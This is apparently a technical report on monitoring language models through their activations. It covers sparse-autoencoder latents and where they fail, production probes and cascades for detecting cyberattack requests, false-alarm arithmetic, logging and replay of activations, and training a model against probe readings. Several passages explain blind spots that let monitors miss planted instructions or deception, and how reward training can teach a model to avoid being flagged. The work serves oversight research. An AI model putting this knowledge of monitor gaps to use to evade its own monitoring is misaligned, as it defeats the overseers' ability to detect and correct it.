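Suppose three latents respond to Python code, English text and planted instructions. Their directions are at right angles, the biases are zero, and k = 2. (A real SAE has thousands of latents, usually many more than the layer has activations.)

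| Input | Python code | English text | Planted instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email: scores | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Email: latents kept | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Code file: scores | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Code file: latents kept | 5 | 4 | 0 |

The planted instruction is equally strong in both inputs, but its latent is inactive on the code file because two other latents score higher. Leaving it out adds 1 to the squared error, while leaving out one of the others would add 16 or 25, so omitting it is correct by the standard used to train the SAE.

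With a penalty, the other latents don't matter in this example. For a feature of strength s, the loss is lowest when the latent's activation is s − λ/2, or zero if s is less than λ/2. The planted-instruction latent would be 0.75 on both inputs with λ = 0.5, and zero on both with λ = 3.

### Concepts with no latent of their own

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real language model, so it is hard to check which ones an SAE has missed. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoids this problem by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known features. Each feature is a direction in a 768-dimensional space, so the features are in superposition. Some tend to occur together, and some occur only when a more general feature is present.

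The researchers trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on this data, so at least three quarters of the features could not have a latent of their own. They chose this size because they expect SAEs for language models to have fewer latents than the model has features.

Each latent was paired with the feature closest to it in direction and tested on how well it detected that feature. The best type of SAE had an average F1 of about 0.88. If precision and recall were equal, the latents would miss about one case in eight. The F1 average covers only latents, so features without one do not lower it. Ordinary probes, trained with labels on the 4,096 most common features, had an average F1 of 0.974.

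Adding latents to an SAE helps less than the larger total suggests, because many of them never activate. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained SAEs of two sizes on Google's Gemma-2-9B. When they increased the number of latents fourfold, from 16,384 to 65,536, the share that were ever active fell from 76.4% to 51.5%. The number in use therefore rose less than threefold, from about 12,500 to 33,800.

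### Splitting and absorption

An SAE may also split a concept over several latents, each of which responds to some of its cases. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) trained an SAE with about 512,000 latents on OpenAI's GPT-4o. With enough training examples, a probe on ten of these latents was competitive at detecting harassment, although about 1,000 latents worked best overall.

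Monitoring a single latent is less reliable. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports that one SAE for Gemma-2-2B scored 80.5% on a test of whether a single latent is enough to detect a given concept.

Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a model represents lying as the direction (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) when the lie is about test results, so those lies produce (1, 1). An SAE could reconstruct such a lie perfectly with two latents, each with an activation of 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A single latent pointing along (1, 1) would also reconstruct it perfectly, but with an activation of √2 and a penalty of about 1.41λ. In a top-k SAE, using the single latent also frees one of the k places.

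Training therefore favours the combined latent, and the general "lying" latent stops activating on lies about test results but still activates on other lies. Someone who reads the texts that most strongly activate this general latent will see only lies, with no sign that one kind is missing.

The SAE that scored 80.5% had a low average absorption score, about 0.05 where 0 means no absorption, but individual latents could still fail on the cases an operator cares about most. Nearly 1,300 of its latents were active per token, so training did little to favour combining them. More training data did not reliably reduce absorption.

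*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) aims to prevent absorption by arranging latents in a tree and allowing a specific latent to be active only if its more general parent is. This stops the specific latent from replacing its parent. However, if the parent is wrongly inactive, the specific latent can't be active either.

An active parent latent can also be misleading. One latent, for example, responds mainly to words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but is weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat". A monitor that treats any value above zero as active would raise a false alarm on these last two words.

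### What the reconstruction leaves out

On the code file, the planted instruction ended up in the reconstruction error, the part of the activations that the decoder fails to rebuild. A low average error does not rule this out, because a rare feature contributes very little to the average.

An SAE can even reconstruct activations well when its latents match the true features poorly. In SynthSAEBench, the SAEs with the lowest reconstruction error were poor at finding the true features. These SAEs choose their latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features overlap more, the reconstructions improved but the latents matched the features less well.

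An operator can recover some of the lost information by reading the encoder's scores before the cutoff. Tillman and Mossing found that a probe on these scores at the last token was competitive with an ordinary probe at judging whether film reviews were positive.

After training, they also replaced the top-k rule with a single threshold for all latents, set so that an average of 64 were active per token. A latent's activation then no longer depends on the scores of the others. In the example above, any threshold below 1 would make the planted-instruction latent active on the code file.

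### Rare latents and paraphrases

Paraphrasing a text may push a latent from just above the cutoff to below it. Huang and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small. They ran texts and their paraphrases through the model, averaged the activations over each text, and counted how many latents active on the original were still active on the paraphrase.

In the largest SAE, with 12,288 latents and k = 128, common latents, which are active on at least half of a large sample of activations, stayed active 95.6% of the time. Rare latents, which are active on 0.5% to 5% of the sample, stayed active only 58.5% of the time. On a larger set of 1,712 pairs, held back for a final check, the figure for rare latents was 46.7%.

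Distance from the cutoff explains much of the difference. Huang and colleagues sorted active latents into eight groups by this distance. Latents in the nearest group stopped activating on 94.1% of paraphrases, compared with 0.6% for the farthest group. A fixed threshold does not remove the problem. In a public SAE for Gemma-2-9B that has a separate threshold for each latent, the figures were 61.8% and 1.5%.

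Across SAEs of three sizes, rare latents stayed active an average of 64.5% of the time when k, the number of latents kept, was 32, but 49.7% when k was 128. This may be because a larger k admits weak activations that a smaller k would exclude. In that case, the average could fall without any strongly active latent becoming less reliable.

To fix this problem, Huang and colleagues added a term to the training loss. For each latent active on the original text, the term compares its score on the paraphrase with the eight scores just below the paraphrase's cutoff. The loss increases if the latent's score does not exceed those eight by a small margin.

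| Model and test | Rare latents still active | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 148 pairs | 58.5% | 70.7% |
| GPT-2 small, 1,712 held-out pairs | 46.7% | 55.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 92.9% | 94.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 64.7% | 63.9% |

The repair raised a different measure of how often rare latents stay active from 0.690 to 0.755. However, the rate at which the same latents were active on paraphrases of unrelated texts also rose, from 0.452 to 0.507, so most of the gain could come from the latents being active more often in general.

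Some latents respond to a particular wording and should stop activating under paraphrase, so these figures include some changes that are not failures. Averaging over a whole text may also give different results from monitoring each token.

A more serious gap is that the study leaves out latents active on less than 0.5% of the sample, because it had too few examples to measure them. These were about 8,800 of the 11,900 latents that were ever active. A latent for an unusual kind of deception would probably be among those left out.

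### Latents and ordinary probes

An operator who has labelled examples can train a probe instead of watching one latent. The probe can read either the original activations or the latents, and researchers have disagreed about which is better.

*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken et al., 2024) found that probes on sparse autoencoder latents had a small advantage over probes on raw activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compared the two on a wide range of tasks. According to Tillman and Mossing, it found little or no benefit from latents in many settings unless the probe used each latent's highest activation across all tokens (max-pooling).

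Tillman and Mossing's own results, from OpenAI, were more favourable. They trained probes to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and positive film reviews. To build a probe from autoencoder latents, they max-pooled every latent, kept the 1,000 whose averages differed most between positive and negative examples, and fitted a logistic regression to them. This probe generally did better than an ordinary probe on the last token, except on film reviews when there were few training examples.

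Part of that advantage may come from using every token. Max-pooling did not help with the original activations, so the main comparison was with a probe that used only one token. Using only one token can make a probe much worse, as it did for McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes probes. Kantamneni and colleagues found benefits from probes that use attention to combine tokens. A fairer test would compare max-pooled latents with such a probe.

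The latent probes were also less dependable on new kinds of input. Tillman and Mossing trained probes to detect harassment and violence in English text and tested them on other languages. They also trained probes on single messages and tested them on longer conversations. In two of the four cases, latent probes did worse on the new data than ordinary probes that had matched them on familiar data.

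When there was enough compute to run the model again, it worked better to ask the model whether the text contained the category and probe the activations at the end of that question. This method needed fewer labelled examples and transferred well. The paper also mentions, as informal evidence, that a much smaller model trained specifically for moderation matched or slightly beat all of these methods on harassment and violence.

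SynthSAEBench later found that probes on the original activations outperformed single latents, but it did not test probes that combine many latents, such as Tillman and Mossing's.

### Finding something to look for

Latents have a clearer advantage when there are no labelled examples. A probe for deception can't be trained without cases of deception, but an SAE learns its latents from ordinary text.

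An analyst could rank the latents by how much their average activation differs between two sets of conversations, such as those from before and after a model update. Reading the texts that activate the top few latents might suggest a behaviour nobody had thought to test. The analyst could then label some of the flagged conversations and train a probe on them. Latents can also help show what an existing probe has learned, as in the attempt to decompose Gemma's truth probe.

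SAEs have had mixed results in audits of models with implanted behaviour. A latent's apparent meaning can also be wrong, as with BERT's unit 221. Benchmarks test this by having a language model describe a latent and checking whether the description predicts where the latent is active. The Gemma-2-2B SAE with the absorption score of 0.05 scored only about 0.71 out of 1 on this test.

### Whether retraining finds the same latents

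An operator who retrains an SAE may also lose the latent that a monitor depends on. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For each comparison, they paired the latents one to one by the similarity of their encoder directions, and again by the similarity of their decoder directions. They counted two latents as a strict match only if both methods paired them and both cosine similarities exceeded 0.7.

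| Type of SAE | Training tokens | Both pairings agree | Strict match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, with a penalty | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU, with a penalty | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |
| Top-k, averaged over a batch | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| Top-k, averaged over a batch | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

Reconstruction quality was a poor indicator of this problem. For one ReLU SAE, the score for how well its reconstruction preserved the model's next-token predictions was 0.993 with 5 million tokens and 0.995 with 500 million.

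Even when the two pairings agree, the matched latents can have different meanings. In one case, both pairings matched latent 411 in the smaller run to latent 2629 in the reference. Latent 411 responded to medical topics, particularly cancer, while latent 2629 responded to mathematical expressions and code. A monitor that applied latent 411's label to latent 2629 would flag mathematical expressions and code as medical content.

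This experiment varied the amount of data but did not repeat the same training run. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier work by Paulo and Belrose, which found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learned substantially different latents. They also cite Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who found that the unstable latents carry little predictive signal and fall into groups that span similar directions across training runs. Monitoring a whole group may therefore be safer than monitoring one latent.

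### Whether a task uses the same components each time

Another way to avoid depending on one latent is to record the whole circuit, meaning all the components that matter for a task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether circuits stay the same across examples and whether they differ between tasks. They used five models with about 3 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, science questions and the name task on which researchers found backup heads.

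For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated every component's effect on the answer and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consists of the components that made this list for at least half of the examples. They then calculated two quantities:

reuse = average share of an example's list that belongs to the task's circuit

specificity gap = accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by ablating another task's circuit

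| Components | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole feed-forward parts | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Individual feed-forward units | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

The large components are similar across examples, but also across tasks, so recording them reveals little about which task the model is doing. Circuits of individual units are specific to a task but contain only a small part of what the model uses on any one example. Ablating that small part still did a lot of damage on most tasks, but none on the name task, perhaps because the model relies mainly on attention heads there.

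SAE latents showed the same trade-off. Li and Subramani tested them only in Gemma-2-2B, where the latents were about as specific as individual units and only slightly more consistent.

Which components are selected also depends on the method. A second way of estimating each component's effect produced the same contrast between large and small components, but for the same task, only 23% of the heads and feed-forward parts selected by either method were selected by both.

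### What a silent latent rules out

By itself, a silent latent shows only that its score missed the cutoff at the recorded tokens. How far this lowers the chance that the concept is present depends on how often the latent catches the concept:

P(present | silent) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

Here p is the share of conversations that contain the concept, r is the share of those in which the latent is active, and q is the share of other conversations in which it is active. Suppose p is 1% and q is zero. If r is 88%, finding the latent inactive lowers the chance that the concept is present from 1% to 0.12%. If r is 50%, the chance falls only to 0.5%.

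The operator has to measure r on known cases of the concept, in varied wording and with the same SAE and cutoff that the monitor uses. The operator also needs a separate value for each kind of case that matters. A latent that detects 88% of all lies may detect none about test results, in which case the absence of a detection would leave the chance of such a lie almost unchanged. For a kind of deception that nobody has yet caught, r is unknown, so the operator cannot say how much less likely that deception is when the latent detects nothing.

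## Monitoring and logging in running systems

A developer testing a monitor offline can read every layer and check doubtful cases by hand, but a monitor on a running system has to score every request as it arrives. Developers therefore look for ways to reduce the compute it needs, each of which leaves something out. Having a second language model read every conversation can double the total compute if the two models are about equally capable. A probe adds very little, because the model computes the activations anyway.

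### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's attempts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed probes that now run in Gemini products, but the paper's error rates come from test sets, not live traffic.

Their probes read one layer, halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash, and score every token of the prompt. The probe then pools these scores into a single classification. Suppose a harmful prompt has ten tokens, of which three consecutive tokens score 3 and the rest score 0. A harmless prompt of the same length has one stray token that scores 4.

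| Pooling rule | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Average, after adding 990 tokens that score 0 | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| Highest token | 3 | 4 |
| Highest running average | 2.63 | 2 |
| Highest average over three neighbouring tokens | 3 | 1.33 |

The running average adds half of each new score to half of the previous average. A threshold of 0.5 on the plain average separates the harmful short prompt from the harmless one, but both averages fall far below it when the prompts get longer. Ranking by the highest token score puts the harmless prompt above the harmful one. The last two rules rank them correctly at either length.

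An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily:

score = sum of exp(q·y) × (v·y) ÷ sum of exp(q·y)

Here y is the output of a small neural network applied to a token's activations, q and v are learned lists of weights, and both sums run over all tokens. The full version adds up several such scores, one per attention head. This scoring method also fails in long prompts. If q·y is 8 for one harmful token and 0 for all the others, the harmful token gets 75% of the weight in a 1,000-token prompt but only 0.3% in a 900,000-token prompt.

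Kramár and colleagues tried two main fixes. MultiMax takes the highest value of v·y for each attention head and adds these up. The probe they selected for further tests computes the attention-weighted average within every window of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average. They trained both on short prompts only, then tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens and consisted mostly of computer code.

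| Classifier | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | Missed attacks, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% |
| Linear probe, running average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% | 5.41% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% | 29.34% |
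| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.76% | 15.31% | 0.4% | 30.50% |
| Ten-token windows | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% |

Rules that keep only the highest score rarely miss an attack in a long prompt, but they raise more false alarms on long prompts because more windows could wrongly pass the threshold. If each window independently had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, about 0.1% of 1,000-token prompts would trigger a false alarm, compared with 59% of 900,000-token prompts. Averaging over ten tokens reduces this risk by smoothing out single stray scores.

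The running average looks best on multi-turn attacks, but it flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 11% for the ten-token windows.

### What the training data added

Adding long prompts to the training data cut the share of long attacks that the attention probe missed from 87.88% to 1.34%. It also made training 22 times more expensive, because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. Pooling over the ten-token windows achieved most of this gain without any long training prompts, so here a better pooling rule could largely replace more varied data.

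It helped much less with multi-turn attacks. Only 41 of the 3,175 training examples were multi-turn attacks, and the selected probe still missed about a quarter of those in the test. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation needs both better architectures and varied data, but only the long-prompt comparison isolates the effect of the data.

They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs. The final design missed 4.76% of long attacks and had a false alarm rate of 1.72% on long prompts. But AlphaEvolve used some long prompts to score the candidates, so this result is weaker evidence that a design can handle long prompts without having seen any.

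On twelve public datasets where the training and test examples came from the same source, plain attention probes did at least as well as the windowed ones. The new pooling rules therefore seem to help mainly with the change in length.

### How much a miss should count

Each probe needs a threshold, and Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. When they counted it as fifty times as bad, the windowed design's false alarm rate on short prompts fell from 0.7% to 0.21%, but the share of short attacks it missed rose from 8.58% to 16.71%.

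The choice of weighting also affects whether the probe outperforms a language model. Gemini 2.5 Flash has a lower total error than the windowed probe with the ten-to-one weighting (2.04% against 2.64%), but the probe has the lower error with the fifty-to-one weighting (0.88% against 1.32%). The individual error rates are a safer guide than these totals, because applying the stated ten-to-one weighting to Flash's nine published error rates gives about 3.1%, not 2.04%.

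All the classifiers remain vulnerable to people who deliberately try to get past them.

### Sending doubtful cases to a larger model

A cascade uses a classifier that needs little compute for most cases and one that needs more for the rest. In Kramár and colleagues' version, the probe clears any prompt that scores below a lower threshold and flags any that scores above an upper one. Flash classifies the prompts in between.

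One part of the paper says the error was lowest when about 8% of prompts were sent to Flash, but an appendix gives about 3% for the same setting. The paper also reports that a cascade can have a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, which would mean sending about 2% of prompts to Flash if those prompts were of average length. The probe alone costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as Flash. Most of the error ranges overlap, so the evidence for the savings is much stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy.

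A cascade can correct the probe only when the probe's score falls between the two thresholds. An attack that scores below the lower threshold never reaches Flash, even if Flash would have detected it.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic, uses a different rule, in which a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes anything it flags to a more accurate one. A flag at the first stage doesn't cause a refusal, so the first classifier can use a low threshold even though this produces many false alarms. This design cut the extra computing by a factor of 5.4 compared with Anthropic's earlier single classifier, with similar robustness. The researchers then found that combining linear probes with classifiers that read the text improved performance. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) notes how similar the Google and Anthropic designs are,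 although the two groups worked independently.

A second classifier is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. In their work on high-stakes conversations, McKenzie and colleagues improved a probe's results by averaging its predictions with those of a small, less accurate language model.

Probes also have narrower commercial uses. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes on sparse autoencoder latents that detect personal information for Rakuten's AI agents. Goodfire reports that these probes performed about as well as a language model asked to judge the text, at far lower cost, and transferred from synthetic to real data much better than other probes. Tillman and Mossing found latent probes less dependable on some new kinds of input, so the better transfer may depend on the task.

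### How many alarms are real

Suppose a monitor catches 94% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 8.7% of safe ones, and one session in 1,000 is bad. In 100,000 sessions, it raises 94 correct alarms and 8,691 false ones, so about 1.1% of its alarms are real. Reviewing all the alarms at five minutes each would take about 730 hours. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

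The Gemini error rates can show what a second check might add. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, all prompts are short, and the system acts only if both the windowed probe and Flash flag a prompt. These are the results for a million prompts:

| Monitor | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 914 | 6,993 | 12% |
| Both, if their mistakes overlap completely | 914 | 2,997 | 23% |
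| Both, if their mistakes are independent | 836 | 21 | 98% |

To tell which of the last two rows is closer to the truth, an operator has to run both classifiers on the same examples and count how often they are wrong together, since their separate error rates don't measure this overlap. Some overlap is likely, because both can wrongly flag a harmless question about security.

The false alarm rate depends on the mix of traffic. The windowed probe flagged 6.71% of harmless questions that superficially resemble attacks, almost ten times its rate on ordinary short prompts. A service used mainly by security professionals would therefore see many more false alarms.

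### Storing activations or replaying the text

When an alarm turns out to be important, investigators may want to read other layers or try a new probe. They can do this only if someone stored the activations or can recompute them.

In a model with 80 layers and a residual stream of 8,192 numbers, each stored in 2 bytes, storing the residual stream activations for one token takes 80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes, or about 1.3 MB, excluding feed-forward units. Storing them for only one layer takes about 16 KB. The table shows the storage needed for a million conversations of 1,000 tokens each.

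| What is stored | Size |
|---|---|
| Every layer of the residual stream | 1,300 TB |
| One layer | 16 TB |
| Token numbers, at 4 bytes each | 0.004 TB |

Researchers make the same trade-off when they train probes. Kramár and colleagues recommend storing activations on disk, which lets them try new designs quickly, but they use only one layer. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses many layers and recommends recomputing the activations during training.

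A single project can record activations at large scale. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infra at Frontier Scale* describes adding activation recording to the software that serves Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, and finishing the work in one overnight run. Keeping activations from all traffic indefinitely would be a much larger commitment.

The cheaper option is to keep the tokens and run them through the model again when needed. In a test on Qwen3-14B, this worked almost as well as using live activations for Oldfield and colleagues, who held several things fixed:

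- the model's weights
- the exact tokens, including the prompt and any tool calls and results
- the numerical precision and the versions of the main software
- the batch size, meaning the number of requests processed together

They also controlled which low-level routines computed attention.

Storing readable text instead of token numbers may not be enough to replay a conversation, because the same text can often be split into tokens in more than one way. The log also has to include hidden instructions such as the system prompt. If the operator altered the activations during the run, for example by steering the model, the replay has to repeat the alteration. If the developer has deleted an old version of the model, nobody can replay its conversations.

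Replay also happens after the model has acted, so it can't prevent the action. An operator can run one probe that takes little compute during every session, store the session's tokens, and replay suspicious sessions with more thorough monitors.

### When the same prompt gives different numbers

Even with the same weights and tokens, a model can produce slightly different activations because computers round numbers, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Batch size can affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers, so a reading may depend on how many other requests arrive at the same moment.

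*Same Probe, Different Numbers*, the September 2026 study of probes on film reviews, also tested whether batch size and number format affect a probe's classifications. It added a spam-detection task, tried three batch sizes and three number formats, and compared how each probe classified the same examples across pairs of runs.

| Where the probe reads | Verdicts that changed | Changed when the tokens matched | Changed when the tokens differed | Average change in accuracy |
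|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of prompt | 0.08% | – | – | 0.04 points |
| 5th new token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 points |
| 10th new token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 points |
| 20th new token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 points |

At the end of the prompt, both runs have processed the same text, and fewer than one in 1,000 of the probe's verdicts differ between them. During generation, a rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. The model then continues from different text, so the probe receives different activations. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing only the batch size led to different tokens in 25% of examples by the 20th new token. With 32-bit numbers, it changed no tokens or verdicts.

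Most of these changes don't show up in accuracy because they cancel out. If 14 verdicts in 1,000 go from right to wrong and 14 others go from wrong to right, 28 have changed but accuracy is the same. At the 20th token, the changes split almost evenly between the two directions, and AUROC moved by at most 0.05 percentage points. The probes therefore ranked examples about as well as before, but some examples near the threshold got a different verdict.

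Someone investigating an alarm has a strong reason to replay the stored tokens rather than ask the model to answer the prompt again. A new answer may contain different words, so a different verdict on it wouldn't show that the original alarm was wrong.

The study tested two easy classification tasks with small batches. Its author expects safety probes to be more sensitive, because their cases are harder and their thresholds allow very few false alarms.

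A much more serious failure than rounding occurred with Gemma-3-4B, which produced numbers too large for float16, another 16-bit format. Most of the stored activations became "not a number", a code for an invalid result. In standard computer arithmetic, such a value never counts as above a threshold. A monitor that raises an alarm only for scores above its threshold would therefore not raise one for any input, so it needs a separate check for invalid readings.

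### What sampling misses

An operator can also save money by reading only some tokens, layers or sessions. Suppose an unwanted behaviour is visible in the activations for only 20 tokens of a 5,000-token session. A monitor that reads 50 random tokens has about an 18% chance of reading at least one of those 20 (1 − 0.996^50). If it also checks only one session in ten, that chance falls to about 1.8%.

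If a behaviour spans 20 consecutive tokens in a 5,000-token sequence, reading activations at every 20th token takes 250 readings and always includes one of those 20. The same number of random readings would miss them all 37% of the time. Regular spacing can still miss a shorter passage. Attention may also carry a trace of the behaviour to later tokens, which would make the real chance of detection higher than these figures.

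Layers are harder to sample because a probe trained on one layer usually won't work on another, so an operator who wants to alternate between layers needs a probe for each. Even then, a monitor reading layer 40 in a given session would miss a signal that appears only in layer 60.

Saving only the sessions that trigger an alarm leaves no examples of what the monitor misses. The monitor that catches 94% of bad sessions leaves six undetected among about 91,000 unflagged sessions, or one in about 15,000. An investigator would have to review roughly 45,000 randomly chosen unflagged sessions for a 95% chance of finding even one bad session. Keeping the tokens of every session makes this search easier, because a monitor that uses more compute can replay them and pick out likely misses for people to review.

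### Rewarding a model for its probe readings

Developers can use a probe's reading to train a model as well as to monitor it. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath of Goodfire discuss an early method for reducing hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The method combines a probe with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to produce answers that earn a higher reward.

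According to a summary by Rosa Del Mar (2026), when the probe gives a high reading while the model is writing, the method inserts text that prompts the model to check what it has just said. The method also uses the reading to help set the reward during training. The inserted text reportedly accounted for much of the improvement, so a fall in false statements does not by itself show how much the reward contributed.

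Training a model to reduce a probe's flags can make the probe less informative. Suppose a model makes 200 false statements in a set of answers, and the probe flags 160 of them. After training, the probe flags only 40. If the model now makes 50 false statements, the probe still detects 80% of them, and the training has worked. If the model still makes 180, the probe detects only 22%, and the training has mostly taught the model to avoid being flagged. The probe flags 40 statements in both cases, so only an independent fact-check can distinguish them.

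Goodfire reduced this risk by running the probe on a copy of the model whose weights stay fixed during training. The copy processes the answers that the trained model writes. Because the probe never reads the trained model's own activations, the model can't improve its reward by changing how it represents false statements internally. It can affect the probe's reading only through the text, but this could still lead to unwanted changes, such as vaguer statements that earn a better reward.

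Using the frozen copy also limits what the probe can detect. The probe can recognise a false statement from the text and the original model's stored information, but it cannot detect anything the trained model represents but leaves out of its output. This limitation matters less for detecting factual errors than it would for detecting hidden intentions.

A more direct method calculates which changes to the model's activations would lower the probe's score, then adjusts the model's weights to produce them. According to Rosa Del Mar, one study found that this can make a probe fail almost immediately, and that the quality of the probe matters.

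A developer who has trained a model on a probe's readings should therefore measure the probe's error rates again, using labelled answers from the updated model. If the old probe now fails, training a new one on some of those answers can help show whether the activations still carry the information, as it did for probes that failed on new data.
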